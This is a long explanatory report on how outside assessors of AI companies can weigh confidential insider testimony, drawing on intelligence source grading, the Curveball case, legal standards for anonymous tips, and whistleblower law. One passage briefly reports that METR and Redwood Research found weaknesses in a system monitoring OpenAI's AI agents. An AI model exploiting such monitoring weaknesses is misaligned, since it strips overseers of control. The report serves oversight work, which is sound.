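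The effect of closeness also depends on what the assessor reports. Suppose an independent assessor would call the risk low 90% of the time when it is low and 20% of the time when it is high. Her reassurance is then 4.5 times as likely when the risk is low as when it is high. A friendly assessor might call the risk low 95% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high, so her reassurance is only about 1.6 times as likely when the risk is low. If both assessors issue a warning in all other cases, a warning from either is 8 times as likely when the risk is high as when it is low. Readers who accept Gyges's criticism should therefore discount METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low much more than its statement that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold.

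This reasoning assumes that a friendly assessor would be reluctant to give the warning. That assumption fits METR's criticism of Anthropic's public wording, which the company had no obvious reason to want, better than it fits the finding that AI is speeding up research. That finding might please investors before a share sale, and Anthropic's chief executive was already citing the trend in his call for the industry to slow down. Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, so neither side has much incentive to look for errors in them.

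The argument for access is that outsiders would know far less without it. Apollo Research points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing a finished model could not have caught it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its AI agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. These findings don't answer Gyges's complaint that a company should not choose its own inspector, though they do show that an inspector chosen by the company can still find weaknesses it would prefer not to have.

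In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders will generally have to trust that a group like METR is not lying, but should not have to trust its interpretation of difficult evidence. She proposes that assessors publish their evidence and methods, so that other scientists can tell which assessors are competent and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She wrote this in September, six weeks before her own organisation, METR, published an assessment without most of its best evidence. By her standard, the public can judge METR's analysis of the test scores fairly well but can hardly judge its use of the redacted evidence.

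Details of interviews are a little easier to disclose than trade secrets. METR could publish its questions, how it chose the interviewees, and how many of them gave each answer, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. A different assessor with no friends at the company could then put the same questions to another 15 employees. Similar answers would make METR's social ties matter less, while differences would show readers which parts of its account to doubt.

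## How intelligence agencies grade their sources

Intelligence officers also write for readers who can't meet the source. The officer who recruits an informant knows their name and history, but the analyst who uses the informant's reports usually doesn't, and the president or minister who reads the analysis knows even less. Agencies therefore attach a grade or a short description to what a source tells them.

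### The Admiralty code

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the best-known grading system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
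| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other, independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable: right most of the time | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but fits what is known |
| C | Fairly reliable: sometimes right, with some doubts | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, and fits part of what is known |
| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts | 4 | Doubtful: possible, but does not make much sense |
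| E | Unreliable: a history of false reports | 5 | Improbable: contradicts what is known |
| F | Cannot be judged: no history to go on | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

The grades F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgment. They are not the worst grades, and an F source may turn out to be excellent.

Officers are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately because a reliable source can repeat a false rumour and a habitual liar can tell the truth. If an officer rates a claim as credible just because he trusts the source, a reader will see a good letter and a good number and think there are two reasons to believe the claim when there is only one.

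Suppose an assessor used the code to grade the researcher who told her that his company had cut a required test from four weeks to one. He would get an F because she has never dealt with him, and his claim would get a 6 if she knows nothing else about the test. Yet his statement raised her estimate from 10% to 40%, which was reason enough to ask for the records. The F6 grade doesn't reflect this because neither scale covers what he was in a position to know. A researcher who ran the test and one who overheard a conversation about it would both get an F6.

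A second researcher then gives the same account. If the two learned of the cut independently, she can change the 6 to a 1 and raise her estimate to 80%. If both heard it from the same engineer, she should keep the 6 and leave her estimate near 40%.

Finally she obtains computer logs that show no testing in the third week. With two independent witnesses, the logs raise her estimate from 80% to almost 99%, but the claim is already graded 1, so its grade doesn't change. The logs also show that the first researcher was right once, so she might move him from F to C. That should affect only how she treats his next claim. If she also treated his C as evidence that the company cut this test, she would be counting the logs twice.

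### How officers use the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied how the code was used in practice. According to *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969), they examined every message that two US Army divisions filed during seven days of a field exercise. Officers left out the ratings when they had to write on plain paper instead of a standard form. Samet (1975) gives the main results in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Fewer than half of the reports had ratings. In those that did, the letter and number matched, as in A1 or C3, 87% of the time, and 74% of all ratings were B2.

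With so many Bs and 2s, roughly 60% of the pairs would have matched even if officers had chosen the letter and the number independently, but the observed 87% is well above that. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, suggest that officers favor B2 because it presents their information as valuable without making them sound overconfident or uncritical. But when three-quarters of reports get the same grade, that grade does little to help a reader choose between them.

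A matching pair such as B2 can be a reasonable guess. Samet points out that if an officer knows only that a source is right about 80% of the time, his best estimate of the chance that the source's next report is right is also 80%. But an officer who has no other information should write B6, which means that nobody has compared the report with other evidence, because B2 implies that someone has.

In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answers on accuracy nearly half the time. Researchers gave some of them a flow chart of yes-or-no questions leading to the right grade, but Ringel and colleagues report that these officers were neither faster nor more accurate than those without it.

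Readers also disagree about what the grades mean. Samet tested 37 army captains who were about to finish a course for intelligence officers. He asked how likely a report was to be true if its source was "fairly reliable" (grade C), and their answers ranged from 40% to 80%. They gave the same range for "possibly true". The captains agreed much more on the order of the grades. When Samet ranked the 25 combinations from A1 to E5 by the probabilities each captain gave them, the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89.

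He also gave them pairs of conflicting reports, each predicting an attack on a different camp. In every pair, one report had the better letter and the other the better number, such as A3 against C1. The captains believed the report with the better number 72% of the time, and 78% of the time when they repeated the task two weeks later. When they assigned probabilities, a one-step drop in accuracy (his term for credibility) lowered their estimate by about 15 percentage points, compared with 7 points for a one-step drop in reliability. Only ten of the 37 captains treated the two scales as independent, as the army's manual told them to.

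Samet suggested replacing both scales with one number, the probability that the report is true. This would prevent two readers from interpreting the same rating as 40% and 80%, but it would make it harder for assessors to build on each other's work. The 40% in the example of the shortened test includes the assessor's own starting estimate of 10%, so a colleague who started at 30% could not use it directly. If she knew that the statement had a likelihood ratio of 6, she could apply that to her own estimate and get 72%.

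More recent experiments are less clear about which scale matters more. Researchers asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to rate information with various pairs of grades. The analysts thought E1 information was somewhat more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but there was no clear difference for less extreme pairs, such as A3 and C1. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they gave more weight to the source, so an assessor who asks colleagues whether a claim is "trustworthy" may get their opinion of the person who made it. In the same experiments, 175 members of the public gave much the same answers as the analysts, so professional training seems to have made little difference.

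The experiments also tested whether people contradict themselves more when the letter and number conflict. Mandel and three colleagues had reported in 2023 that they do. But when researchers measured inconsistency differently, the effect disappeared from both the old and new data, and they now consider the question open.

*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) accepts that officers pay more attention to credibility and proposes a formal method that starts with credibility, then adjusts the rating for the source's reliability. Irwin and Mandel go further. They argue that the existing methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity", and they would replace fixed scales with flexible guidelines that suit the context. Their approach is better for AI assessments because nearly every AI insider would get an F for reliability, and the reader needs to know what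 the insider saw and why they came forward.

### What the US directives require

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis by US intelligence agencies, including rules for explaining sources in words. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (Van Gelder, 2019) lists the five main standards, which include objectivity, timeliness and independence from politics. The fifth is a set of more detailed "tradecraft" standards, under which analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate what sources reported from what the analysts assumed or concluded.

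The directive also assigns numerical ranges to words about probability. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "likely" 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95% and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. After her first interview, the assessor's estimate was 40%, so she would have to call the shortened test "unlikely". Although that is correct, a reader might conclude that the interview counted against the claim, so she should add that it raised her estimate from 10%.

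Confidence is separate from likelihood, and the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The further new evidence could move an estimate, the less confidence an analyst should have in it. After one interview, the assessor puts the likelihood at 40%, but the logs could raise it to 92% or lower it to 7%, so her confidence in the 40% should be low.

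Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources and to write source descriptors, short notes on each source's strengths and weaknesses. A related standard for public sources calls for "factors that affect or indicate the quality or credibility" of the source, according to Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*. For a human source, these factors can include access, motive, possible bias and expertise. Directive 203 also strongly encourages a source summary statement, in which the analyst assesses all the sources together and explains which matter most to the main conclusions.

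The citations must also let readers find the original material. According to pangearesearch's *Show Your Work*, readers can then check the analyst's interpretation and look for context the analyst left out. Agencies can require this because their readers have security clearances. The public can't look up a confidential interview with an AI researcher, so the descriptor has to include more information.

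These rules do not guarantee good analysis, because an analyst can describe a source's access and motives in the required form and still believe a source who is lying. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which issues the directives, has a rating scale for scoring reports against the tradecraft standards. When researchers tested how consistently trained people could apply such standards, individual raters agreed poorly, and reliable scores required groups of at least three. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) discusses three tests of quality and finds none of them perfect: whether analysts followed the standards, whether they were right, and whether a decision-maker found the work useful.

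### A model source statement

For the shortened test, an assessor could write:

> The company almost certainly ended this test after one week instead of four. Two current or former technical staff told us so in separate interviews. One had seen the revised schedule. The other had direct knowledge of the test and says they have not discussed it together. At least one of them disagreed with the decision and wants stricter rules on testing. We had not dealt with either person before and have not checked any of their earlier claims. Computer logs supplied by the company show no testing in the third week. The company says new software made a shorter test sufficient, which we have not verified. We have high confidence that the test was shortened but low confidence about the reason.

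The statement has about 120 words and covers access, motive, track record and corroboration. "Current or former" and "at least one of them" make the sources harder to identify while withholding little from the reader. If only a few people saw the schedule, the assessor should replace "had seen the revised schedule" with "had direct knowledge".

She should include the source's motive even if it makes the claim look weaker. A reader who later discovers that a source was campaigning for regulation may distrust the whole document, including the logs. The Gladstone report described one important source's access but gave much less information about motive and corroboration.

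### Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq had built laboratories on trucks to make biological weapons. In its 2005 report, the WMD Commission, a US presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, traced how his story became one of the main arguments for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The Germans passed his account to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002 the US agencies stated in a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had mobile facilities for producing biological weapons. The commission found that this claim rested almost entirely on Curveball. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, repeated the claim to the UN Security Council in February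 2003.

US intelligence officers had never questioned Curveball. The Germans refused to give them access and said he would not speak to Americans. One Defense Department official working with the CIA met him in May 2000, for a medical check. The official noticed that he seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. The DIA did not check whether he was telling the truth, because it saw its job as passing on the reports. CIA analysts believed him largely because his account was detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already thought about Iraq.

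Three other sources seemed to confirm the story. One came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The DIA warned in May 2002 that this man was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report on the laboratories. Analysts used the report again in the Estimate and in Powell's speech. Another source, an asylum seeker, took back his account in October 2003. Under the Admiralty code, an officer who accepted these sources as independent could have given Curveball's claim a 1.

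Analysts also explained away evidence against him. He said the trucks entered and left one site by a particular route, but satellite images showed a wall across it. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. If the analysts would have believed him with or without a wall, the images could not be used to test his story.

In April 2002, before the war, another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, though the service was inclined to believe much of what he reported. That autumn a German official warned a CIA division chief that Curveball might be making things up. Nobody told Powell or the Estimate's readers about these doubts. CIA officers later said they had raised the problem with senior managers, but the agency's director, George Tenet, and his deputy denied hearing such warnings.

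The CIA questioned Curveball in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and two months later it concluded that he had invented his story. Investigators had learned that he lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started working on the laboratories. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein's government.

A good source descriptor could have warned readers in two sentences that the claim depended on one asylum seeker, that no American intelligence officer had questioned him, and that the service handling him could not verify his account. It would not have exposed him, since it would have given neither his name nor his job. But someone would have had to collect the doubts from several agencies, and the DIA, the CIA and the Germans could each assume that another was responsible for checking him.

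### British practice and the Butler review

Britain's own inquiry, led by Lord Butler, reported in July 2004. Butler described how the Secret Intelligence Service, or MI6, is supposed to check its agents. One group of officers runs the agents, while another, called requirements officers, decides whether a report is good enough to send out and how to describe its source. Butler found that this check had weakened after cuts in the 1990s, partly because requirements officers had joined the teams whose reports they were meant to question.

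After the war MI6 re-examined its main human sources on Iraq. It still considered two of them reliable, and Butler noted that their reports on chemical and biological weapons had been less worrying than those from the others. A third knew some subjects well but on others repeated what he had heard in his circle. A fourth relied on a contact whose reports Butler considered open to doubt. MI6 withdrew the reports of a fifth. Curveball's reports on biological weapons, which came through a foreign service, were also seriously flawed.

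Because of this pattern, an interviewer who gives the most space to the most frightening account may be giving it to the least reliable source. She can guard against this by checking the frightening accounts first and printing what the better-placed sources told her, even if it is dull.

The British government also dropped qualifications when it presented intelligence to the public. Its September 2002 dossier claimed that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Butler concluded that the government should not have included this claim without explaining what kind of weapons the report was thought to mean. He also found that the dossier left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was, so readers thought the evidence was firmer than it was. Anthropic's public "not yet" about a doubling of its research speed was a milder case of the same problem.

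Secrecy also kept evidence from people who could have spotted a mistake. Shortly before the dossier appeared, MI6 received a report about Iraqi weapons production from a new source it was still testing. It showed the report to a few senior officials but not to the government's specialists in chemical and biological weapons, some of whom thought the dossier's wording was too strong. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003, and Butler thought the specialists should have seen it. A second assessor who reads redacted evidence in confidence could catch a similar mistake at an AI company.

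### What differs for AI assessors

Agencies can get to know a source over years. They can confirm where he worked, ask him questions they already know the answers to, send him to find out more, and compare his reports with later events. If a source has been right in 18 of 20 reports that an agency could check, his true accuracy rate is probably between 68% and 99%. Most AI assessors meet a source once. Even if they confirm his claim, one success is very little evidence of how often he is right, so they have to rely much more on how he knows and what the records show.

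METR could easily change some of this. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times since 2025, and it could privately record what each interviewee claimed and whether the claim proved correct, using code numbers instead of names. After a few years it would know whether staff who predict rapid progress tend to be right. It would need to store the key to the code numbers where Anthropic could not access it.

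Asking a source to find out more is riskier, because an employee who searches for a file on an assessor's behalf may leave a trace in the company's systems and lose her job. A journalist usually can't get the file from the company, and so may have to accept a weaker claim to keep the source safe.

AI insiders are often experts, so they can explain what they saw and why it matters. Their expertise makes honest mistakes less likely, since an engineer is less likely than a stranger to confuse a shortened test with a smaller one, but it protects less against deception. Curveball was also an engineer, and analysts believed him partly because of his technical detail. A dishonest AI researcher would also know which details sound convincing to another researcher.

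AI assessors' strongest advantage is that they can sometimes inspect the workplace. UN weapons inspectors were out of Iraq from December 1998 to November 2002, so they could not visit the sites Curveball described when he first reported them. An assessor inside an AI company may be able to check a claim about a test against the logs the same day. If the company refuses to let her see the logs or meet the people who ran the test, she is in much the same position as the CIA when it depended on German intelligence.

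## How courts and regulators treat whistleblowers and anonymous tips

An assessor must decide whether to ask for a company's logs before knowing what they contain. Courts and regulators make similar decisions when an employee reports wrongdoing or a stranger sends an unsigned letter. A tip too weak to support a conviction may be enough to open an inquiry, and judges have spent decades deciding what further evidence investigators need before each later step.

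### More evidence for more serious steps

A US agency needs almost no evidence to open an inquiry. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to get a warrant to search a home. In most civil cases, a court can find a defendant liable if the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

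Judges avoid expressing standards of proof as numbers. In a survey published in 1982, the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff asked federal judges to do so, and their average answers were roughly 30% for reasonable suspicion, 45% for probable cause and 90% for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The standards differ because mistakes at each step have different costs. Suppose that ignoring a true claim does harm b, and acting on a false one does harm c. If the claim has probability p of being true, acting is better when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

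p > c / (b + c).

If an assessor thinks missing a shortened test would be 19 times as bad as asking for logs she did not need, she should ask for the logs whenever p is above 5%. If she thinks publishing a false accusation would be nine times as bad as leaving out a true one, she should publish only when p is above 90%. In the invented example, p was 40% after her first interview, so she should have asked for the logs but not yet published. Empty logs raised p to 92%, which was enough to publish.

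Criminal defendants in the United States also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, so prosecutors need documents and people who will testify. By the time of the verdict, the original tip may no longer matter. In a risk assessment, however, the confidential statement is often the only evidence readers get.

### Anonymous tips to the police

In May 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an unsigned letter accusing a married couple of selling drugs. The writer predicted that the wife would drive their car to Florida on 3 May, and that the husband would fly down a few days later and drive it back with drugs in the trunk. Police learned that the husband had booked a flight for 5 May. Federal agents watched him take it, spend the night in a motel room registered in his wife's name, and head north the next morning with a woman in the couple's car. A judge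 issued a search warrant, and police found marijuana in the car and the house.

The Illinois courts rejected the evidence because the letter did not show how the writer knew about the drugs or why anyone should believe him. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). The justices stopped treating the two points as separate requirements and told judges to ask whether all the circumstances together created a "fair probability" of finding evidence. The travel details counted because police had confirmed them independently and because the trip looked like a drug run. The writer got one detail wrong, saying the wife would fly home.

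In *Alabama v. White* (1990), an anonymous caller told police that Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment building at a certain time, get into a brown station wagon with a broken taillight and drive to a named motel, carrying cocaine. Officers watched her leave, followed her and stopped her just before the motel. The court called it a close case but allowed the stop, because a caller who could predict her movements probably knew her affairs well. The dissenting justices said that a neighbour with a grudge could have made the same prediction.

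Confirming details that anyone could see does not show that an anonymous tipster has inside knowledge. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found him there, searched him and found the gun. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the search was illegal. Anyone passing the bus stop could see the shirt, so confirming it helped police identify the man but gave them no reason to think that the caller knew about a hidden gun.

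In *Navarette v. California* (2014), police confirmed even less of the accusation. A woman called the emergency number to report that a pickup truck had just run her off the road, and gave its licence plate. Officers found the truck, followed it for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving, and stopped it anyway. They smelled marijuana and found 30 pounds of it. According to Willamette Law Online's *Navarette v. California* (2014), the stop was legal because the caller had sufficient eyewitness knowledge. She had also called soon after the event, on a line that can trace callers. The four dissenting justices accused the majority of abandoning the normal rule that police must corroborate anonymous tips, and treated the five minutes of good driving as evidence against her report.

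It helps an assessor to separate details that anyone could know from details that require access. An unsigned message that correctly names a company's head of testing is like the tip in Florida v. J.L., which correctly described a suspect's plaid shirt but didn't show that the caller knew about the gun he was said to be carrying. A message that correctly predicts an unannounced change to the launch date is more like the call in Alabama v. White, which predicted a woman's movements before police observed them.

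Even a correct prediction mainly shows that the writer has access, and people with access can be wrong or dishonest. Suppose an unsigned message claims that a test was shortened and predicts the new launch date. An assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the writer is on the launch team. She would give the claim about the test a 40% chance of being true if the writer is on the team and 10% if not, so her overall estimate is 25%. A team member would predict the date correctly 90% of the time, and an outsider 10% of the time. If the prediction comes true, she should be 90% sure that the writer is on the team, but her estimate for the shortened test rises only to 37%. More correct dates could not raise it above 40%, because that is the chance she would give the claim if she were certain the writer was on the team.

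### Unnamed employees in securities suits

Shareholders who sue a US company for fraud often depend on unnamed former employees. A 1995 law requires the shareholders' complaint to state specific facts supporting a "strong inference" that the company meant to deceive or knew it was deceiving. Shareholders normally can't demand internal documents until a judge rules that the complaint is strong enough, so their lawyers have investigators interview former employees, then quote those employees as "confidential witnesses".

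In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), shareholders accused the clothing retailer AnnTaylor of overvaluing old stock that it could hardly sell. A federal appeals court in New York ruled that the shareholders did not have to name their sources. They could rely on other evidence, such as documents, or describe each source well enough to show that someone in that job would probably have the information. Under the second option, a description such as "a former employee" is too vague, but a warehouse manager who counted the stock could qualify.

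A federal appeals court in Chicago was more sceptical in *Higginbotham v. Baxter International* (2007), a suit about fraud at a medical company's Brazilian subsidiary. The complaint relied on five unnamed witnesses. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that such witnesses might have axes to grind, might be lying or might not exist, and that courts should usually discount their statements steeply. The following year the same court accepted unnamed sources in a suit against Tellabs, a maker of telecommunications equipment. That complaint had many sources and described jobs that would have given them first-hand knowledge of the facts.

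A likelihood ratio can show why a reader should discount even an excellent source. A statement from a researcher who ran the test himself had a ratio of 120, which raised the assessor's estimate that the test was shortened from 10% to 93%. A reader who has never met him must also allow for the chance that the assessor misunderstood or invented his statement. Suppose that chance is 5%, and that in such cases she would report a shortened test whether or not it happened. She would then report one with probability 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.62 if the claim is true, and 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 = 0.055 if it is false. The ratio falls to about 11, and the reader's estimate to 56%. If she can persuade readers that the chance is only 1%, their estimate should be about 82%.

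Such an error occurred in *City of Livonia Employees' Retirement System v. Boeing* (2013), in which shareholders accused Boeing of hiding failed stress tests on the wings of its 787 airliner. Their key witness was supposedly a Boeing engineer with direct access to the test files. When Boeing's lawyers questioned him under oath, he denied nearly everything the shareholders' investigator had attributed to him, and he turned out to have worked for a contractor. None of the shareholders' lawyers had spoken to him before filing the complaint, although the investigator had told them she could not verify his account. The Chicago appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit and told the trial judge to consider penalising the lawyers.

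A source may disown a true statement when others in his industry are watching, so the engineer's denial does not prove that the investigator made up his account. An assessor can protect herself against both invented accounts and false denials by interviewing the source with a colleague present, reading the claims back to him, and asking him to approve a written version, which she keeps where the company can't find it. She should also check that he held the job he describes. Whoever signs the assessment should speak to any source that a main conclusion depends on.

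Judges in these suits are only deciding whether a case may continue. If it does, the shareholders can demand documents and question named witnesses. A claim that passes the *Novak* test is therefore worth investigating further, but an assessor needs more evidence to state it as fact.

### How the SEC handles a tip

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. A whistleblower who files through a lawyer may stay anonymous while the case is open, but must reveal their identity to the SEC before receiving the money.

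A separate team of lawyers, accountants and market specialists sorts the tips, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The team may pass promising tips to the enforcement staff, who can investigate, or to examiners, who inspect financial firms. With the commission's approval, investigators can demand documents and testimony. Before recommending charges, they usually tell the people or companies they suspect what the specific accusations are and invite a reply. The commissioners then vote on whether to bring a case, and a judge decides it unless the defendant settles.

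The SEC also requires whistleblowers seeking an award to provide original information, which must come from their own knowledge or analysis. Someone who repeats a newspaper story does not qualify. The best whistleblowers help SEC staff find other evidence. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one who explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas.

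Two people filed more than half of the tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, so the number of tips is a poor measure of how many people have something to report.

| Fiscal year | All whistleblower tips | Filed by the same two people | Filed by everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2024 | about 24,980 | over 14,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

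The total rose by 36% in 2024, but Carlton Fields, a law firm, points out that tips from everyone else stayed at about the same level. The two people's tips may also have distorted the SEC's breakdown of tips by subject, which includes them. Market manipulation was the most common subject in 2024, at 37% of tips. If most of the two people's tips were about manipulation, that would explain why it ranked first. A few people could similarly distort the figures of an assessor who opens an anonymous inbox for AI company staff, without the assessor knowing it.

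Few tips lead to an award. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC paid awards to 48 people in fiscal 2025 and made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026. The 48 recipients are equal to about 0.3% of the number of tips that people other than the two heavy filers sent in 2025. This percentage doesn't estimate how many tips are true, because awards often come years after the tip, an award requires penalties above $1 million, and a true report may concern something legal. Orrick (2026), a law firm, reports that the SEC closed 1,095 investigations without enforcement action in fiscal 2025, but an investigator may close a case because the evidence is too weak to win in court.

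The SEC has failed to confirm tips that were right. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment firm over 16 years, and had examined or investigated the firm several times without discovering the fraud. Staff caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations. They could have exposed him by asking an independent clearing house whether his trades had taken place. An AI assessor makes the same mistake by accepting a company's explanation for a missing test without checking it against the logs.

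### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles an allegation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, receives reports more like those of AI safety staff, since many are about whether a company is following safety procedures. It calls a report an allegation until its staff have established whether it is true. The staff divide each report into separate concerns, and a review board decides how to handle each one. The board can send inspectors, ask the plant's owner to investigate and reply, or refer suspected deliberate wrongdoing to a team of investigators.

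Asking the owner takes fewer resources than sending inspectors, but it may expose the source or let a manager investigate himself. The NRC therefore considers whether the details would identify the employee, whether she objects, and whether the people she accuses would control the owner's reply. If the owner replies, NRC staff judge whether the reply is adequate and may check it themselves. They then send the employee their conclusions in writing, so she can object if they misunderstood her.

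An AI assessor could copy most of this. Writing back to the source costs almost nothing and may catch an error before publication.

The NRC also watches for plants where employees are afraid to report. In 2016 it wrote to the owner of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee because it had found that control room operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns. A regulator that judged the plant only by the complaints it received could have taken a lack of complaints for a good sign.

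### How often reports prove right

Companies confirm a larger share of named reports than of anonymous ones. The main figures come from NAVEX, which sells whistleblower hotlines and publishes statistics from its customers. In recent years, these companies have typically confirmed somewhat more than a third of anonymous reports and nearly half of named ones. The figures are a poor guide to claims about AI safety tests because the companies judge reports about themselves and many of the reports concern disputes between colleagues.

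The gap in substantiation rates does not show that anonymous reporters are less truthful. Suppose that half of the reports in each group are true and that investigators never confirm a false one. Suppose also that they confirm 95% of the true named reports but only 70% of the true anonymous ones, because they can't ask an unknown writer as many questions. They would then substantiate 47.5% of named reports and 35% of anonymous ones, which would account for the whole gap. Anonymous reporters may also be less careful, since the students in Lelkes and colleagues' experiments were less accurate when nobody could identify them. Either way, investigators substantiate about a third of anonymous reports, so ignoring such reports would mean missing far too many true ones.

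Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used NAVEX data on more than a million internal reports at US public companies. Companies whose staff reported more later had fewer government fines and lawsuits and paid less in them, probably because managers who hear about a problem early can fix it. But a well-run company may both encourage reports and obey the law, so the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines.

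The result is still a reason not to rank AI companies by the number of complaints. If staff at one company file 40 safety reports in a year and staff at another file four, the first company may have more problems, or its employees may expect someone to listen. An assessor would learn more from what each company did about the reports.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. It is very good at finding hazards but cannot measure them. NASA does not punish anyone and is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does. NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions before they remove the name. The FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days.

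NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem can't show how common it is. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody knows what share of incidents people report. Pilots who fear a penalty have an extra reason to file, so violations that the aviation agency punishes may be overrepresented. If 500 pilots report straying from their assigned altitude one year and 1,000 do the next, the number of incidents may have doubled, or it may have stayed the same while the share reported rose from 10% to 20%. Once analysts have merged reports of the same event, the count is only the minimum number of events that occurred.

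A similar system for AI companies could collect reports of near misses that no public database now records. The reports could establish that a kind of failure happens and help companies look for it, but they could not show which company was safest.

### The law for AI staff in late 2026

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make AI companies more transparent. California passed SB 53 that September, and its whistleblower protections took effect in January 2026. A developer of the most advanced models may not punish certain employees for reporting a danger, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from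 a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but a contractor does not, and an accountant who overhears a conversation probably doesn't either. A broader California law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to the government. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so cutting a test to one week could be a violation if the framework promised four.

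Under California's SB 53, employees can report to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the reporter monthly updates. These provisions meet some of the demands in the 2024 "right to warn" letter, but the law does not protect an employee who talks to a journalist or a private assessor.

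The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects more people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, but their motives do not matter. They can report inside the company or to a public authority. If their employer then dismisses them, it has to prove that it had another reason. The European AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and answer the office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

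Under the directive, an employee may go public if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time. She may also do so if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. A confidential interview with a private assessor is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure, so it has no clear protection. A possible exception is an interview with an assessor hired to run the company's internal reporting channel, which the directive lets companies outsource. That assessor could receive protected reports, but would then be working for the company being assessed. Employees in California may also find a European right hard to enforce against an American employer.

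No federal law in the United States specifically protects AI staff who report safety risks, but some existing laws help in particular cases. The SEC forbids anyone to impede a report to it about a possible securities violation, and in 2024 it fined J.P. Morgan Securities $18 million for settlement agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it first. That July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. Building something dangerous generally does not violate securities law, though misleading investors about safety may. Another federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law, but it does not cover disclosures to an outside assessor.

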